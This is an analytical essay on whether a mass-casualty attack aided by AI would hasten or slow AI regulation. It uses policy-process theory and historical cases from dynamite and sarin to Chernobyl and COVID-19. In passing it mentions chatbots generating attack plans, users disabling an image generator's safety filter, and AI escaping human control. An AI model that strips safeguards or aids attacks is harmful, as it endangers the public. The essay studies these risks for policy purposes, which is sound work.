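# Would a terrorist attack or mass-casualty misuse of AI speed up or slow down its regulation, and do lone individuals matter most?

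## The question and the terms it needs

AI regulation is the law on who may build, sell and use artificial intelligence, and on what conditions. Some people who want more of it expect that a disaster will have to come first, and some who want less fear that a disaster would bring far too much. Both groups often have in mind an attack by terrorists or a single killer, carried out with the help of an AI system. They disagree about what governments would do afterwards, and about whether lone individuals matter more than organised groups and states.

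Suppose a man acting alone kills sixty people at a railway station. He belongs to no organisation and has no relevant training. A week later, investigators open his laptop and find months of conversation with a commercial chatbot that helped him plan the attack.

Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, argues in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026) that a major AI-enabled attack would make "heavy-handed regulations" more likely: direct regulation of safety filters, compulsory data collection and surveillance, export controls, and restrictions on distributing models. Brobst thinks any of these could stunt American AI development to China's benefit.

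Anton Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, expects something feebler. AI's part in a disaster may come to light only after the political moment has passed, and by then legislators will have tightened the rules on cybersecurity, say, and left AI models alone. (Leicht has cyberattacks and pandemics in mind, where the finding could take years. The man at the station left his laptop behind.)

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the race towards superhuman AI, raise a third possibility in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine that after a terrorist uses AI to make a bioweapon, AI companies might argue that the danger was always AI in the wrong hands, and ask to "rush ahead" with a model that defends against pandemics. They admit that this may be too cynical.

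### Three outcomes that come apart

These forecasts seem to conflict partly because they answer different questions: how soon a law follows the attack, whether the law tightens or loosens limits on AI (its direction), and whether the most capable AI systems then improve more slowly or faster (the pace of development). People who say that an attack would "lead to regulation" tend to assume that a quick law will be strict and that a strict law will slow the technology down, but neither is safe to assume.

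In the railway station example, parliament passes a law ten weeks after the attack that sets a fifteen-year prison sentence for anyone who asks a chatbot for help with an attack. The law is fast and strict, but it places no requirements on the company that built the chatbot, which continues training its next model and releases it on schedule.

A quick law can even push a technology forward. The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 alarmed Americans, and Congress passed the National Defense Education Act in less than a year. By 1959 the annual budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds research, was three times its level before the launch, according to *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Sputnik hurt nobody, so it is a poor model of a terrorist attack, but it shows that a shock can quickly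 lead to legislation meant to speed up a technology.

Development might also slow without any law. Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, fears a repeat of the Hindenburg, the German airship that burned in 1937. In *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster*, Frank Landymore quotes his view that the fire "destroyed global interest in airships". In that example, the industry declined because it lost its customers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly warned that one large AI disaster could undermine public trust and stall innovation (CNAS 2025).

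A disaster does not necessarily speed up legislation. *Defocusing Disasters?* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) presents an economic model of how governments respond to climate disasters. In the model, a disaster makes the case for climate policy more vivid, but it also hinders that policy by destroying output and diverting public money to reconstruction. A cyberattack or an epidemic that did heavy economic damage could plausibly affect AI policy in both ways. An attack that killed sixty people at a station would not drain public funds on that scale.

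### What counts as an AI-enabled attack

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. They acknowledge that people will disagree about what is harmful, so they consider only cases that nearly everyone would condemn. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that began with a 2023 summit of governments, also separates malicious use from malfunctions, which include the loss of human control over an AI system.

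An AI-enabled attack is a misuse in which AI gave the attacker material help with planning, skills or execution. The definition requires material help because so many people now use chatbots for everyday tasks. If the man at the station had only asked one to tidy up his farewell letter, his attack would not count as AI-enabled.

Researchers judge whether AI's help is material by its uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from AI over what other tools already give. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) uses open documents, search engines and ordinary software as the baseline. It also finds that existing studies, including those by AI companies, often have too few participants or no control group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence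 does not always support.

Brobst would add that ease of access matters as well as availability, because people are more likely to use information that is easier to get, even when it is also available elsewhere. That seems right, and it means that researchers who check only whether the facts were already public will understate what a chatbot contributes. Politicians, though, may act before anyone measures that contribution. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that chatbots can generate plans for terrorist attacks, though generating a plan in a test does not show how much an attacker would gain from reading it. Talk 1200's *AI Chatbots Generate Terror Plans, GAO Report Finds* (2026) reported that Senator Maggie Hassan called for congressional action.

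Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack and whether AI materially helped. Identifying the attacker is ordinary police work. Establishing AI's role is newer and harder, and the question can stay open long after an arrest. ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* recounts that when Montreal police arrested a teenager they suspected of planning a school attack, they said only that the suspect "is alleged to have used artificial intelligence". Public belief may not match the facts. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that an event can change AI policy only if people see AI as its cause, and that whether AI really was the cause is not critical.

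How easily misuse can be prevented or traced depends a good deal on which model the attacker used. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time. Most such companies run their models on their own computers and give users access over the internet, so they can refuse requests, close accounts and search their records after an attack. Those records are unreliable evidence, because a company may not have kept them or may prefer to hide what it finds, and an attacker can spread the work over several accounts. An open-weight model leaves fewer records to search, because anyone can download its trained parameters, the numbers that make it work, and run it beyond the developer's control. Misuse of such models is harder to prevent and to trace, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, which summarises the findings of Bengio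 and colleagues.

AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both valuable civilian uses and seriously harmful ones. So do many other technologies. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US military academy at West Point, traces modern terrorism partly to dynamite, the telegraph and the steam-powered printing press. Anderljung and Hazell describe an AI example from 2021, in which two researchers set a drug-discovery program to look for poisonous molecules instead, and within hours it had listed more than 40,000. Because the same feature makes the program both useful and dangerous, legislators can seldom ban the harmful uses without also restricting valuable ones.

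"Warning shot" is the loosest of these terms. Here it means an event short of the worst case that makes a larger danger clear to the public and governments. Many writers on AI safety use it more narrowly, for an AI system that escapes human control in public view. *Preparing for a warning shot*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, ties it to misaligned AI, meaning systems whose goals differ from those their makers intended. By that definition, the station attack would not count, because the chatbot did what its user wanted.

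A deeper difficulty with the idea of a warning shot is that people can draw different lessons from the same event. A commenter on Holly Elmore's 2025 essay *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* relays a remark by the writer Gwern that a warning shot is a conclusion, which people have to draw from what they observe. Suppose an attack kills sixty people and there is a chat log. One legislator might conclude that AI is too dangerous to sell, and another that the police should have read the log sooner.

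### What a rule can bind

Legislators who want to act still have to choose whom or what to constrain. Anderljung and Hazell identify places to intervene at every stage of a misuse, from the abilities the attacker needs, through the harm, to the response afterwards. Most of the options fall into five categories. The last column below gives the likely direct effect of each on the pace of AI development.

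| What the rule binds | Examples | Direct effect on pace |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Prison terms for misuse; checks of customers against lists of suspected terrorists | Almost none |
| Access | Compulsory filters on a model's answers; a ban on releasing its parameters | Small, since training can go on |
| Developers | Safety tests before release; limits on training data; liability for harm | Slight to severe, depending on the duty |
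| Materials | Export controls on ingredients of chemical weapons; screening of orders for chemical synthesis | None |
| Computing power | Export controls on AI chips; checks on who rents large data centres | Potentially large |

Limits on computing power are at the severe end of regulation because training the largest models requires hardware that is hard to get, so whoever controls the chips can slow the training. But such a rule may apply to only some developers. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China, which targeted Chinese developers and left American ones free to continue.

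In this table's terms, the filters, surveillance and limits on distribution in Brobst's forecast mostly restrict access and users. Brobst does not explain how they would keep a laboratory from training a better model. They could still cause a real slowdown indirectly, if customers left, revenue fell and engineers moved from research to compliance. But that is a weaker claim than the word "stunt" suggests, and it depends on how much the company loses.

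Rules on access also do little about parameters that people have already downloaded. Anderljung and Hazell note that users could, with trivial effort, switch off the safety filter in an early version of the image generator Stable Diffusion. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as more developers can build them. They therefore urge governments to prepare society for the harm as well. After the station attack, a government that followed only this advice to prepare might spend heavily on station security and emergency medicine but pass no AI law.

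Anderljung and Hazell offer a score that legislators could use to choose between a blunt rule and a narrow one. It multiplies two ratios. The value ratio is the total harm from misuses divided by the total benefit from legitimate uses. The targetedness ratio measures how much more the rule reduces misuses than legitimate uses. A score above 1 means that the rule prevents more harm than benefit.

An invented example shows how an attack could shift the result. Suppose one conversation in a million is a misuse, and an average misuse does 100,000 times as much harm as an ordinary conversation does good. The value ratio is then 0.1. Banning the chatbot stops misuse and ordinary use equally, so the ban has a targetedness of 1 and a score of 0.1, which fails the test badly. A filter that blocks 90% of misuses and 1% of ordinary conversations has a targetedness of 90 and a score of 9. If the attack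 then persuades legislators that misuse is a hundred times worse than they had thought, the ban scores 10 and passes the test. The filter scores 900 and still looks far better, provided that legislators believe the 90% figure, which they may doubt after watching a filter fail.

### What past attacks can show

We can't test the station attack by experiment, so the evidence has to come from attacks that used other technologies. Comparing those attacks requires five facts about each: who attacked, how long a law took to pass, what the law limited, whether it lasted, and what happened to the technology's growth. The delay and the limits bear on the first two outcomes, and the growth bears on the third. Whether the law lasted matters because a strict law that lapses in a few years may leave the technology much as it was. The attacker's identity bears on the dispute about lone individuals and on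 who or what gets blamed. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* suggests that if a hostile state attacks with AI's help, people will direct their anger at that state and may not blame the technology.

Cases of this kind can refute sweeping claims. One law that was passed quickly after a shock and sped up research is enough to disprove the idea that shocks always bring limits. Cases can also reveal a mechanism that nobody had thought of. They are a poor basis for estimating probabilities, partly because there are so few of them and they differ in many ways.

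People also choose their cases already knowing the outcome. Bracy (2026) reports in *AI risks are here* that at a 2026 conference in Dublin, the privacy strategist Simon MacDougall looked back at shocks that had led to regulation, from the sinking of the Titanic to Edward Snowden's leaks about mass surveillance. MacDougall sensibly concluded that the biggest event is not always the one that drives new rules. But his list leaves out the shocks that didn't lead to regulation, so it can't show how often shocks do.

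Advocates can find precedents for opposing predictions, sometimes in the same event. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Covid-19 did not bring a worldwide ban on the riskiest virus research, even though many people suspected a laboratory leak. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, answers that kind of pessimism with the history of American nuclear power. CNAS cites Chernobyl, the 1986 reactor disaster in Soviet Ukraine, as the kind of calamity that would set American AI back, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned that only a disaster on that scale may force governments to regulate, according to Madhyamam's *AI guru Stuart Russell warns of a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster without regulation*.

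The hardest thing to establish is what would have happened without the attack. Wooldridge's airship example shows the problem. Aeroplanes were improving fast in 1937 and might have taken the airships' passengers within a few years even without the Hindenburg fire. If so, the fire only affected the timing of a decline that was coming anyway. The same doubt applies to any law that was already in draft when an attack occurred, and to any industry that was already booming or failing.

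*Warning shots*, a 2026 essay, argues that most past dangers are a poor comparison for AI. Politicians could wait for a disaster before acting on those dangers because their own lives were not at risk, whereas a single AI incident could kill everyone, including them. The essay prefers a comparison with nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. That is a fair point about an AI system that escapes human control, but it applies much less to the man at the station. In his case, one culprit kills sixty people with help from a widely sold product, and governments have faced similar attacks involving other products.

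## How an attack turns into a law

For the killings at the railway station to lead to a statute on AI, people have to notice the attack and keep thinking about it. Someone has to name a cause, and people have to blame the chatbot or its maker as well as the killer. Legislators need a proposal they can use, and a coalition has to pass it before the public loses interest.

Suppose each of those five steps has a 70% chance (an invented figure) of happening once the earlier ones have. Then only about one attack in six would lead to a law on AI (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). Four such attacks would raise the chance of at least one law to about 52% if they were independent, which they wouldn't be. A bill that failed after the first attack would already be written when the second happened, but people who had lived through three attacks might find the fourth less shocking.

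### Kingdon's three streams

Many scholars who study this process start from *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a book by the American political scientist John Kingdon. Kingdon wanted to know why officials took some subjects seriously and neglected others, so between 1976 and 1979 he conducted 247 interviews with people in and around the US federal government who worked on health and transport. He found that officials seldom follow the textbook sequence of spotting a problem, asking for solutions and picking the best one.

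In Kingdon's account, three streams run through government more or less separately: problems, proposals and politics. Officials learn about problems from statistics, crises and complaints about existing programmes. Specialists circulate, criticise and rewrite proposals for years, often with no particular crisis in mind. Politics includes elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. A policy window is the short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, stress that most windows close before anyone uses them.

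The station attack would supply a problem, and it might change the politics. It would not supply a draft law.

Researchers have applied Kingdon's scheme well beyond American health policy. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 meaningful applications between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries. Kingdon may have found something general, or his terms may be loose enough to fit almost anything, and Cairney and Zahariadis worry about the second possibility. The scheme is better for showing where a reform stalled than for predicting whether the next one will pass.

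### Getting noticed

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful and widely known event that pushes a problem onto the agenda. Sixty deaths at a station would surely qualify. But Kingdon thought even major events often fail to hold officials' attention unless they reinforce a worry "already in the back of people's minds".

The partial meltdown at Pennsylvania's Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979 is a good example. It released a negligible amount of radiation and caused no immediate deaths, yet about 140,000 people left their homes. A feature film about a similar accident and a cover-up had opened twelve days earlier.

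Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that some kinds of disaster change policy much more than others. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) attributes part of the difference to the groups already active in each field. Most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda, and organised groups then try to expand or contain the issue. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review for the Brookings Institution, concludes that such events don't automatically create opportunities to change policy. Much depends on how interested the public already was, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether anyone is ready to campaign.

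The Exxon Valdez oil spill shows the difference campaigners can make. The tanker struck a reef in Alaska in 1989 and spilled about ten million gallons of crude oil. Environmental groups were already strong, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. A hurricane may do far more damage, but there is no movement against hurricanes to campaign for a law afterward.

An AI-enabled attack would resemble the oil spill in that campaigners who want limits on AI and companies that oppose them are both well organised. If Birkland is right, the companies would try to contain the issue by presenting the attack as one man's crime, and the campaigners would try to expand it by presenting the chatbot as a defective product.

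An event can also fail at this step because it doesn't seem new. Rachit Dubey found in large experiments that people keep adjusting their idea of what is normal, so gradual change seldom alarms them even when it adds up to a lot. Participants felt more urgency when they saw a record of whether a lake had frozen each winter than when they saw a temperature graph. If criminals use AI for slightly worse things every month, people might see a station attack as part of the same gradual change.

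An attack's technical sophistication does little to impress the public. The LessWrong essay *Warning shots for AI existential risk* contrasts two cyberattacks. In 2015 hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, and Americans queued for petrol.

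### Naming a cause and placing blame

Police might establish within a week that a chatbot had helped the killer, and the public could accept that and still blame only him. Evidence can establish the cause, but blame also depends on what people already believe and on who gets their account out first. Cairney and Zahariadis note that advocates often win attention with simple emotional appeals or by blaming particular social groups. After the station attack, somebody would try to blame the killer's religion, his nationality or his psychiatrist.

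Communication scholars such as Shanto Iyengar distinguish episodic news coverage, which treats an event as a single case, from thematic coverage, which treats it as an instance of something wider. The Oil Pollution Act dealt with the spill as a single case. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of shocks in the history of technology, the act phased in double hulls for tankers and kept some ships out of the sound where the spill had happened. It did not limit the use of oil. Public concern about climate change was rising in the same period, but apparently for other reasons. A similarly narrow law after the station attack would require chatbots to refuse questions about railway stations.

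A disaster can also turn people against a technology that didn't cause it. In the 1980s and 1990s, mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease, spread in Britain because farmers had fed cattle the remains of other animals. Genetic modification had nothing to do with it, but AI Impacts lists the scandal among the events that turned Europeans against genetically modified food. Opposition rose by double digits in many countries between 1996 and 1999. Supermarkets withdrew the products, and national bans grew into an effective EU moratorium.

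That causal story is rather loose. AI Impacts attributes the same consequences to the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which harmed no one, and warns that it studied some of its examples less closely than others. Still, the episode suggests that a disaster can set back a technology that didn't cause it. A government might restrict AI after an attack in which the chatbot's help was trivial, and leave it alone after one in which the help was decisive.

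### A bill in the drawer

If people do blame the chatbot, legislators need a proposal to vote on. Specialists take years to make one acceptable. According to Kingdon, it must be technically workable, fit the values of experts in the field, have a tolerable cost, and have some chance of winning over the public and elected politicians. A proposal drafted only after the attack will usually come too late. Cairney and Zahariadis add that officials may give a problem sustained attention only when they know a solution exists.

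Kingdon calls the people who match proposals to problems "policy entrepreneurs". They spend their time, money and reputation promoting a favourite proposal. They keep it ready and wait for a problem to attach it to, which need not be the one they first had in mind.

Bill Clinton's 1993 health care plan failed at this step. The problem was clear and a new president wanted to act, but the specialists had not settled on a proposal. Kingdon distinguishes the governmental agenda, the subjects officials take seriously, from the decision agenda, the shorter list of subjects they are about to decide on. Health care reached the governmental agenda but then struggled to reach the decision agenda.

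For AI, this suggests a bias towards simple laws. A law that imposes a prison sentence for asking a chatbot to help plan a murder takes a page of text and no technical standards, while a law that requires testing models before release needs agreement on which models, which tests, who runs them and what counts as failing. Unless somebody has settled these questions beforehand, legislators in a hurry will probably choose the prison sentence, which doesn't change the pace of AI development.

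The companies will have drafts too. Khanal and colleagues (2025), cited by Signé, argue that the largest technology companies have become "super policy entrepreneurs" that can influence all three of Kingdon's streams at once. These companies draw attention to some problems and away from others, offer their own products as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research. A small campaign group would have trouble competing with that in the week after an attack.

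### Finding the votes

The president and his appointees came up as important in 94% of Kingdon's interviews, and the mass media in only 26%. He concluded that journalists mostly reported what the government was already doing. Interest groups mattered a great deal, but more often by blocking proposals than by promoting them. The 26% figure may be out of date because social media have since given the public new ways to raise an issue, but the finding about blocking is probably less dated.

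Signé credits Herweg and colleagues (2015) with a model that splits Kingdon's window into an agenda window, which produces a proposal, and a decision window, which determines whether the proposal passes. Party numbers and veto powers matter mostly in the decision window. Øvald (2024) thinks that the agenda window often produces only a commitment. For example, a prime minister might promise "action on AI" at the scene of an attack, but the bargaining would come later, among people who may want something else in return.

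Public outcry may not carry much weight in that bargaining. Schiff (2024), whose study Signé also reviews, found that attention to AI on social media led attention in Congress when people were discussing the economics of AI, but not when they were discussing its ethics. A terrorist attack fits neither category, so the finding doesn't show how Congress would react to one.

### After the public moves on

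The economist Anthony Downs, in *Up and down with ecology* (1972), described how Americans lose interest in problems they haven't solved. At first, only experts and interest groups are worried. A dramatic event then causes public alarm and great confidence that the country can fix the problem quickly. Gradually, people realise what a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from what causes the problem. They become discouraged, threatened or bored, and another issue takes its place. After that, the problem gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals of interest.

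Downs thought problems were prone to this cycle if they hurt only a minority, arose from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and were not exciting in themselves or had stopped being so. The misuse of chatbots has all three features, because few people will ever be near an attack, a great many use chatbots, and news crews have little to film after the funerals.

This decline seems to happen even when the harm is deliberate. The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012) quotes the political scientist Danny Hayes, who describes an avalanche of news after a shooting and then an inevitable fall in coverage. Hayes adds that journalists find it hard to build a compelling story around consensus. If so, an attack might leave the news sooner when all parties demand the same response than when they disagree.

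For AI, what remains after the alarm matters more than how long the headlines last. Downs believed that the agencies and programmes created during the alarm nearly always survive it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) checked this against 2,071 foundings, closures and replacements of US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Activity in most policy areas had a clear peak decade, during or just after the peak of public concern. In the five areas with a marked difference between the years before and after the peak, activity was on average 66% higher afterwards.

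Their figures support Downs, with limits. They counted organisations, which is weak evidence of how strict the rules were, and activity did fade in some fields. Public works had sixteen such events in the 1930s and none in the 1970s. Much of the later activity also consisted of replacing one body with another. Downs's own example of a survivor was the Office of Economic Opportunity, founded for the War on Poverty in the 1960s, but Congress abolished its successor in 1981.

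A law can also lose force after it passes, because legislators leave the details to officials. After the 2008 financial crisis, the American public paid attention long enough for Congress to pass a large package of bank regulation in 2010. The package had few specifics, so agencies had to write the rules while the banks' lobbyists were still paying attention and most voters were not. A law requiring AI companies to take "reasonable precautions" would be vulnerable to the same lobbying.

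### Four scares and what governments signed

Treaties are harder to get than national laws because no legislature can impose them. One AI policy analyst compared four scares to see when a warning shot led to an international agreement. The table describes each scare using the same five facts as the other cases here, except that it lists a cause instead of an attacker.

| Scare | Cause | Time to an agreement | What it required | Did it last? | The technology afterwards |
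|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Equipment failure and operators' errors | No treaty; US industry founded a safety institute within nine months | Better training, inspections and emergency plans | Yes | Many US reactors cancelled, though cancellations had begun earlier |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Reactor explosion | Two treaties within five months | Warning other countries of an accident; helping them after one | Yes | Italy closed its plants; the Soviet Union built more slowly |
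| Ozone hole, 1985 | Industrial chemicals (CFCs) | Two years from the discovery, thirteen from the first theory | Phasing out the chemicals | Yes | Ozone-depleting substances down 98% from 1990 |
| COVID-19, 2019 | Disputed | More than five years | Sharing of samples and medical supplies | Too early to tell; the US stayed out | Vaccine research sped up |

The analyst found five conditions that favoured agreement: an existing institution that could convene governments, clear attribution, harm that crossed borders, aligned political interests, and a ready solution. Chernobyl met them unusually well. Swedish workers detected the fallout two days after the explosion, so the Soviet government could not keep the accident secret. The Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose staff knew both reactors and treaties. For comparison, governments spent nine years negotiating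 the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

Countries agreed to regulate CFCs soon after scientists found the ozone hole in 1985, but chemists had proposed in 1974 that CFCs destroyed ozone, and industry had resisted regulation for a decade. By the time the hole was found, a UN body had done the preparatory work for a treaty, and the manufacturer DuPont had profitable substitutes, which led it to support regulation. Agreement was harder after COVID-19, which did far more harm, because nobody could settle where the virus had come from and the United States and China were already at odds.

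The analyst draws the five conditions from only four cases and offers them as a rough guide. The 2011 Fukushima reactor disaster in Japan doesn't fit them well. It received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, its cause was clear and the atomic agency was still in place, yet governments agreed only on a non-binding plan. Germany nevertheless decided to close all its reactors, while the treaties that followed Chernobyl did not limit any. National decisions are therefore at least as important as treaties for judging whether an attack would slow AI.

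Two of the conditions, harm that crosses borders and an institution to convene governments, matter mainly for treaties. The other three are close to what Kingdon and Birkland found for domestic policy. The station attack could lead to a national law even if its harm stayed within one country, but it would be a weak basis for a treaty.

### What malice changes

None of these events is known to have been intentional. When a reactor explodes, people can blame the design, the operators or the regulator, and any law that addresses these will be about reactors. After a murder, there is a murderer to blame, so legislators can respond with longer sentences and more police, and feel that they have dealt with the matter.

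The cases in the AI Impacts catalogue that come closest to malice are American medical research scandals. In the Tuskegee study, government researchers left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe how the disease progressed. The press exposed the study in 1972, Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, and federally funded institutions have had to submit research on human subjects to review boards ever since. Medical research kept growing. But the culprits belonged to the institutions that the law went on to regulate, whereas the man at the station was only a customer.

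In other ways, malice makes a law more likely. Police can seize an attacker's laptop, and some attackers want credit, so AI's role may become known sooner than the origin of a virus. Few politicians want to be seen defending something that helped a killer. Attacks, unlike accidents, can also inspire imitators, and a second attack would restart the cycle that Downs described. That could keep public attention on the issue for years, although the next attacker might use a different chatbot from the one the law addressed.

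### An engineered pandemic

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* sets out eight criteria for a warning shot that works. It argues for halting the race to superhuman AI and counts weaker laws as failures. The third column of this table gives its reasoning about a pandemic that someone causes with AI's help, and the last column applies the same criteria to the station attack.

| Criterion | What it requires | Pandemic | Station attack |
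|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible | Plausible | Plausible |
| Timely | Governments can still act | Doubtful, since they may be overwhelmed while AI keeps improving | Yes, since the state still functions |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Yes | Yes |
| Sudden | People experience it as a moment | Yes | Yes |
| Unexpected | It changes people's beliefs | Yes | Partly, since mass killings are familiar |
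| Attributed | People see AI as a cause | Weak | Strong, if the chat log comes out |
| Backlash | Anger turns against AI development | Weak | Uncertain, since the killer competes for blame |
| Response available | A proposal and its advocates are ready | Not graded, as it hardly depends on the event | Depends on earlier drafting |

Kingdon's view that events work by reinforcing a worry people already have seems to conflict with the idea that surprise matters. Perhaps the most effective warning shot would confirm what the public already half believed about AI, but be much worse than anyone had pictured.

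In the pandemic case, the first obstacle is attribution. Investigators would have to show that someone had made the virus, and scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19 and about where the 1918 influenza began. Investigators would also have to show that AI had materially helped. A virus designed with AI's help might look no different from one designed without it, so the proof would probably have to come from an AI company's records. But companies may keep a conversation for long only if their filters flagged it as dangerous, and a filter that failed to stop the conversation may also have failed to flag it.

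After COVID-19, widespread suspicion of a laboratory leak did not substitute for agreement about the cause, at least while the two sides were also political opponents. AI Impacts found that the suspected leak had brought no significant change in the rules on virus research by 2023. This suggests that proof can matter, even though the essay holds that perceived responsibility is what counts.

Even if investigators found the records and everyone accepted them, a backlash against AI might not follow. Doctors would be using AI to search for a vaccine, and the news would regularly cover its benefits to medicine. Governments could reasonably respond to public anger by spending more on defense, including better disease surveillance and more AI to run it. That spending is not assured either. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, and governments have since done surprisingly little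 to stockpile protective equipment or clean the air in buildings.

So the larger disaster might well do less to advance AI regulation. If an attack killed sixty people and left a readable chat log, legislators would know which product was involved, which company made it and what went wrong. After a pandemic that killed millions, they might not know any of this for years.

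## Explosives and poisons: attacks followed by controls on materials

Bombings and gas attacks resemble the station attack more closely than reactor accidents or oil spills do, because someone deliberately killed people with chemicals that industry makes in bulk for peaceful purposes, or with a poison made from them. The table gives the five facts for four such cases. The European Union's rules on bomb ingredients have their own row because they turned out very differently from the American ones.

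| Case | Who attacked | Time to a law | What it limited | Did it last? | The industry afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamite, Britain, 1883 | Fenians, an organised group | 26 days after a bombing in Whitehall, 5 after police found a large store | Possession without a lawful purpose | Yes, still in force | Kept growing |
| Sarin, Japan, 1995 | Aum Shinrikyo, a cult | 16 days | Chemical weapons and the chemicals used to make them | Yes | No visible slowdown |
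| Fertiliser, United States, 1995 | Timothy McVeigh, with an accomplice | 12 years and 8 months | Sales of ammonium nitrate | The law did, but its main rule was never finished | Farmers were already switching to other fertilisers |
| Bomb ingredients, EU | Various small groups and individuals | Rules in 2013, after many attacks | Sales to the general public | Yes, and stricter since 2019 | Little affected |
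| Chemical plants, United States, 2001 | Al-Qaeda | 5 years | Security at high-risk plants | No, lapsed in 2023 | No visible slowdown |

### Dynamite

Irish republicans known as Fenians, with money and men from the United States, began bombing British cities in 1881. Dynamite, which Alfred Nobel had patented in 1867, allowed one person to carry enough explosive to wreck a building. In March 1883 a bomb damaged a government office in Whitehall. Three weeks later, police in Birmingham raided a shop whose tenant posed as a paperhanger while making nitroglycerine, the explosive in dynamite. The Liverpool Mercury's *The Dynamite Plot* reported that his landlady had thought him "quiet and gentlemanly".

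Early the same day, London police arrested a man from Birmingham who had nearly 90 kilograms of what seemed to be the same liquid. Four days later, on Monday 9 April, nobody in the Commons opposed the bill from the Home Secretary, Sir William Harcourt. It went through every stage there that evening, the Lords passed it before eleven, and it became law the next morning, The Spectator's *News of the Week* reported.

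The Act set a maximum sentence of life in prison for causing a dangerous explosion and twenty years for plotting one. Under its fourth section, anyone who had explosives in suspicious circumstances faced up to fourteen years unless he could show a lawful purpose, which moved the burden of proof to the defendant. The Act's definition of "explosive substance" included the ingredients, because otherwise a bomb-maker could keep them in separate rooms and defy the police.

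Harcourt could produce all this in days because he took most of it from existing laws. In Hansard's *Commons Chamber*, he explains that the shifted burden of proof came from an 1861 law on burglars' tools, reasoning that a man who had to account for a picklock could surely account for a hundredweight of nitroglycerine. The power to question witnesses before anyone had been arrested came from Irish crime laws, and the search powers came from the Explosives Act of 1875. Kingdon's point about ready proposals applies here, although the proposal was a set of old clauses rather than a finished bill.

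Lord Salisbury, who led the Opposition in the Lords, made the only serious objection. He accepted that the emergency was real and would have supported a temporary law, but he thought the government was using a panic to change the criminal law permanently. He pointed out that the bill covered ingredients including sulphuric acid, sawdust and cotton waste, and recalled the chemist Liebig's remark that you could judge a country's prosperity by how much sulphuric acid it made.

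The Lord Chancellor replied that prosecutions would need both reasonable suspicion and the Attorney General's consent. He said this conspiracy might pass, but the explosives would remain dangerous and easy to make, so the remedy should be permanent. He also argued that the alarm was justified because the plot was the work of an organised conspiracy and not of "some chance individual", according to Hansard.

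Salisbury was right that Parliament had hardly read the bill, but he was wrong if he expected it to hurt the chemical trade. The 1883 Act applied to people who held explosives without good reason, while factories continued to operate under the safety rules of 1875. It had no obvious effect on the industry's growth. Nobel's works at Ardeer in Scotland became one of the largest explosives factories in the world, and his British company was one of the four that merged in 1926 to form the chemical giant ICI.

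Parliament could have chosen a much harsher measure. The Spectator's *The Dynamite Bill* argued that if the Act failed, the government should buy every dynamite factory in the country and become the sole manufacturer. It noted that English mining had managed perfectly well before nitroglycerine. Respectable opinion was therefore willing, at least in principle, to sacrifice an industry. The bombings continued, and in January 1885 explosions damaged the Tower of London and the Houses of Parliament, but the government never took over the factories. The campaign then gradually ended, having killed few people. A deadlier one might have led the government to try the Spectator's proposal.

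The *Explosive Substances Act 1883* is still on the statute book, more than a century after the Fenians disappeared. Parliament has amended section 4, and the Crown Prosecution Service issues guidance on using the Act.

### Sarin

On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on three Tokyo subway lines that meet under the government district. Thirteen people died and more than 5,000 sought medical care, according to Ahmed (2025). The toll would probably have been far higher if the cult's chemists had been more skilled.

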